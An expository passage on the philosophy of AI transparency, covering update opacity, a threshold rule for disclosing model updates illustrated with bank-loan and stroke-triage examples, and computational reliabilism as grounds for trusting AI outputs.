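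In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) interpret update opacity as access opacity over time. It depends on whether a particular user has access to the elements relevant to a change in the model. She need not know the change's complete causal history, but she must understand enough to identify the main reason the outputs differ, tell others about it and act on it. Ferrario and Hatherley also extend the idea from new versions of a model to any change in the system that affects its outputs or what those outputs mean for users, such as a new threshold or a redesigned screen.

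The newer reading covers more cases than the original definition. Suppose the bank reduces the penalty for a missed payment in its points table from six points to four. An applicant who had 10 points now has 12, so the bank approves the application. A loan officer who started this week knows every row of the new table and can explain the approval, but she can't explain why the bank refused the same application last month. Experts who compared the two tables would see the reason, so this isn't update opacity on Hatherley's definition, but it is update opacity for the officer on the 2026 reading. The current table can be fully transparent to a user who wants to explain today's decisions, even though the change is opaque to that user.

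Ferrario and Hatherley describe three ways in which access to a change can fail. There may be no usable record of it. A record may exist but the user may be unable to get to it, for instance because it is in technical files she can't open in time. Or she may have the record but be unable to use it because it is too detailed, abstract or technical for her.

### Which updates to disclose

Telling every user about every update would overwhelm them, but without any notice they would keep relying on habits that no longer fit the model. Developers can't stop all updates either, because a model's accuracy tends to fall as the world changes. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose a threshold.

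Ferrario and Hatherley start from the AI Act, which requires a new assessment after an unplanned change that affects a high-risk system's compliance, or after any change to its intended purpose. Smaller changes are allowed, but they can still alter how people should use the outputs. To track these changes, they turn to machine learning operations (MLOps), the engineering practice of monitoring and maintaining models in use.

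The provider first chooses several measures of whether the system works, such as accuracy, stability and the effectiveness of human oversight. The results at time t form a list of numbers, m(t). A function L assigns each list to one of a few levels, so the system's level at time t is T(t) = L(m(t)). For example, if accuracy is the only measure, the boundaries between three levels might be 0.68 and 0.9. A fall from 0.95 to 0.92 then leaves the system at the top level, while a fall below 0.9 moves it down a level and requires action, such as reassessing the system or returning to the old version.

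The disclosure rule is for updates that don't change the level. If t₀ is the time when people started using the system and tᵢ the time of an update, the provider must disclose the update when

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

where Δ measures how far apart the two lists are and ε is a threshold for the context. The simplest choice for Δ is the sum of the absolute differences.

For example, the bank could track its network's accuracy and its approval rate for applicants with less than two years in their jobs, and set ε at 0.05.

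| | Accuracy | Approval rate for this group | Distance from the start | Disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0 | |
| First update | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.02 | No |
| Second update | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.10 | Yes |

Comparing each update with the starting point can hide a large change from one update to the next. Suppose accuracy stays the same and the approval rate goes from 0.40 to 0.44 and then to 0.36. Each new rate differs from the original by only 0.04, so the bank discloses nothing, although the second update lowered the rate by 0.08. A loan officer who had got used to the first update would receive no warning.

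Averages can also hide what Hatherley's definition describes. If the bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and an update turns 60 approvals into refusals and 60 refusals into approvals, the approval rate is still 60 per cent, but 120 people with unchanged applications get a different answer. The rule can handle both problems if the provider also compares each version with the previous one and measures the share of changed decisions. Ferrario and Hatherley leave the choice of measures and thresholds to be justified case by case.

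The formula determines when to disclose an update, but not to whom or in what form. Ferrario and Hatherley base both on people's roles. People who use the system in their daily work need brief, practical information at the point of use, managers responsible for risk need structured summaries, and auditors need full records with the evidence behind the update. Letting ε vary by role would also fit this approach, since a change that makes no difference to the loan officer's work may matter to the auditor.

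### A change in stroke triage

Ferrario and Hatherley's main example is an imaginary system for emergency stroke care. It uses brain scans, the patient's age, the time symptoms began and a stroke severity score. It recommends treating the patient on site, transferring them to a specialist stroke centre, or monitoring them and deciding later. Doctors have only minutes to act, so they depend on what they have learned about how the system usually behaves.

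After eight months, new software on the hospitals' scanners changes the images slightly. The provider retrains the model on recent cases and adjusts its decision threshold. Overall performance improves a little and the system stays at the top level. But the model now weights the scans showing blood flow differently and recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate strokes. Recommendations in borderline cases also change more often than before.

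If the change exceeds the threshold, doctors see a short banner with the date of the update and a warning that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may have changed. They can tap it to open a summary of which recommendations changed, for whom and in which direction. Auditors get a full log.

A doctor who reads only the banner learns where the change is but not what it does. She has to open the summary to find out whether to expect more transfers or fewer, and she may not have time. It would be better to put the direction of the change in the banner.

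Ferrario and Hatherley then imagine that a hospital keeps a patient who should have been transferred under observation, and the patient gets worse. The doctor made the decision four days after the update, without knowing about it. The provider can prove that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can prove that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed. Ferrario and Hatherley want providers to record that users received and acknowledged each notice, which would help establish who was responsible. But a doctor can acknowledge a banner just to clear the screen, so this record would be evidence of disclosure, not of access. They also recommend testing how different ways of presenting updates affect what users do.

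### Relying on a system without access to its workings

The doctors in this example never understood how the model assessed a scan, and relied on it because it had worked. According to computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek proposed for simulations in 2018, such reliance can be justified. Their view adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs.

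Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the view to machine learning. A person is justified in believing a system's output if and only if a reliable system produced it, and a reliable system is one that gives correct outputs most of the time over an appropriate range of cases. A good record is not enough, because the system must also be disposed to do well in cases it hasn't yet met. Durán sorts the signs of reliability into three types:

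- **Technical performance**, such as a comparison of predicted disease progression with the records of earlier patients.
- **Scientific practice**, including expert knowledge and links to established theories.
- **Social assessment**, in which other researchers debate and test the results.

One of his examples involves all three. A system called BenevolentAI searched medical data and papers, then suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers objected that the drug could weaken patients' defences against viruses, and the debate helped settle which patients the suggestion was sound for.

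Durán contrasts this with a system that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from more than 1,850 identity photographs. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. Wu and Zhang could have identified the facial traits behind each result, such as the curve of the mouth, but knowing those traits wouldn't have justified anyone in believing someone was a criminal. Durán considers the system unreliable despite its score because it isn't connected to what researchers know about crime.

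The example shows that access to a system's workings isn't sufficient for a justified belief in its outputs, but such access may still be necessary. We can tell that the classifier has no connection with criminology only because we know that its inputs are photographs and know where its labels came from. These are facts about the list of features and the training sample, which are relevant elements for anyone judging the classifier's reliability.

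### What users must know about the evidence

If nobody can follow a system's calculations, it may seem that nobody can check the evidence for its reliability. Durán and Formanek illustrate this worry with a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated. If the program that supplies its random starting positions doesn't produce random numbers, we can't trust the results, even if the rest of the simulation works well.

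Durán and Formanek answer in two steps. To be justified in believing an output, a researcher doesn't have to justify the computation that produced it. But if she claims that a method for checking the computation is reliable, she has to give reasons. Those reasons may depend on further methods, for which others must have reasons in turn. Goldman's theory has no second step, and they add it because scientists do question their methods of testing. They admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

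In 2026, Durán adds that human limits restrict our access to some signs of reliability, and that no single sign is decisive for every system. He also stresses that people divide the work. Programmers use modules that others wrote, statistical methods that others validated and instruments that others calibrated. No one person has to know all the evidence, but any claim that a system is reliable remains provisional.

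This means that the loan officer can rely on the network's scores without knowing what any weight does. If she has to defend that reliance, she needs reasons to trust the tests. The bank tested the network on loans it had granted, so good results don't show how well the network predicts repayment among the kinds of people the bank used to refuse. She therefore needs to know where the data came from, or to rely on someone who does. Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. He cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had been successful in the United States, but only a fraction of its recommendations matched the best judgment of doctors in South Korea and Denmark.

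The people who produce the evidence usually need more access than those who rely on it. For example, only someone who can alter a simulation's structure can test whether its result holds when that structure changes. Computational reliabilism thus reduces what each user must know, but it does so partly by passing the task to specialists.

An update also weakens this evidence, because the record of success comes from the old version. Ferrario and Hatherley's rule would help a user who judges the model by its reliability alone, since she could use it to tell when the measured behaviour has moved away from what she knew, without looking inside the model.

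Evidence of reliability is also enough for only some purposes. It can justify the loan officer in believing that an applicant probably won't repay, but the applicant can't learn from it what to change. The auditor needs more than evidence of average accuracy, because a network that predicts repayment well on average may still treat one group unfairly.
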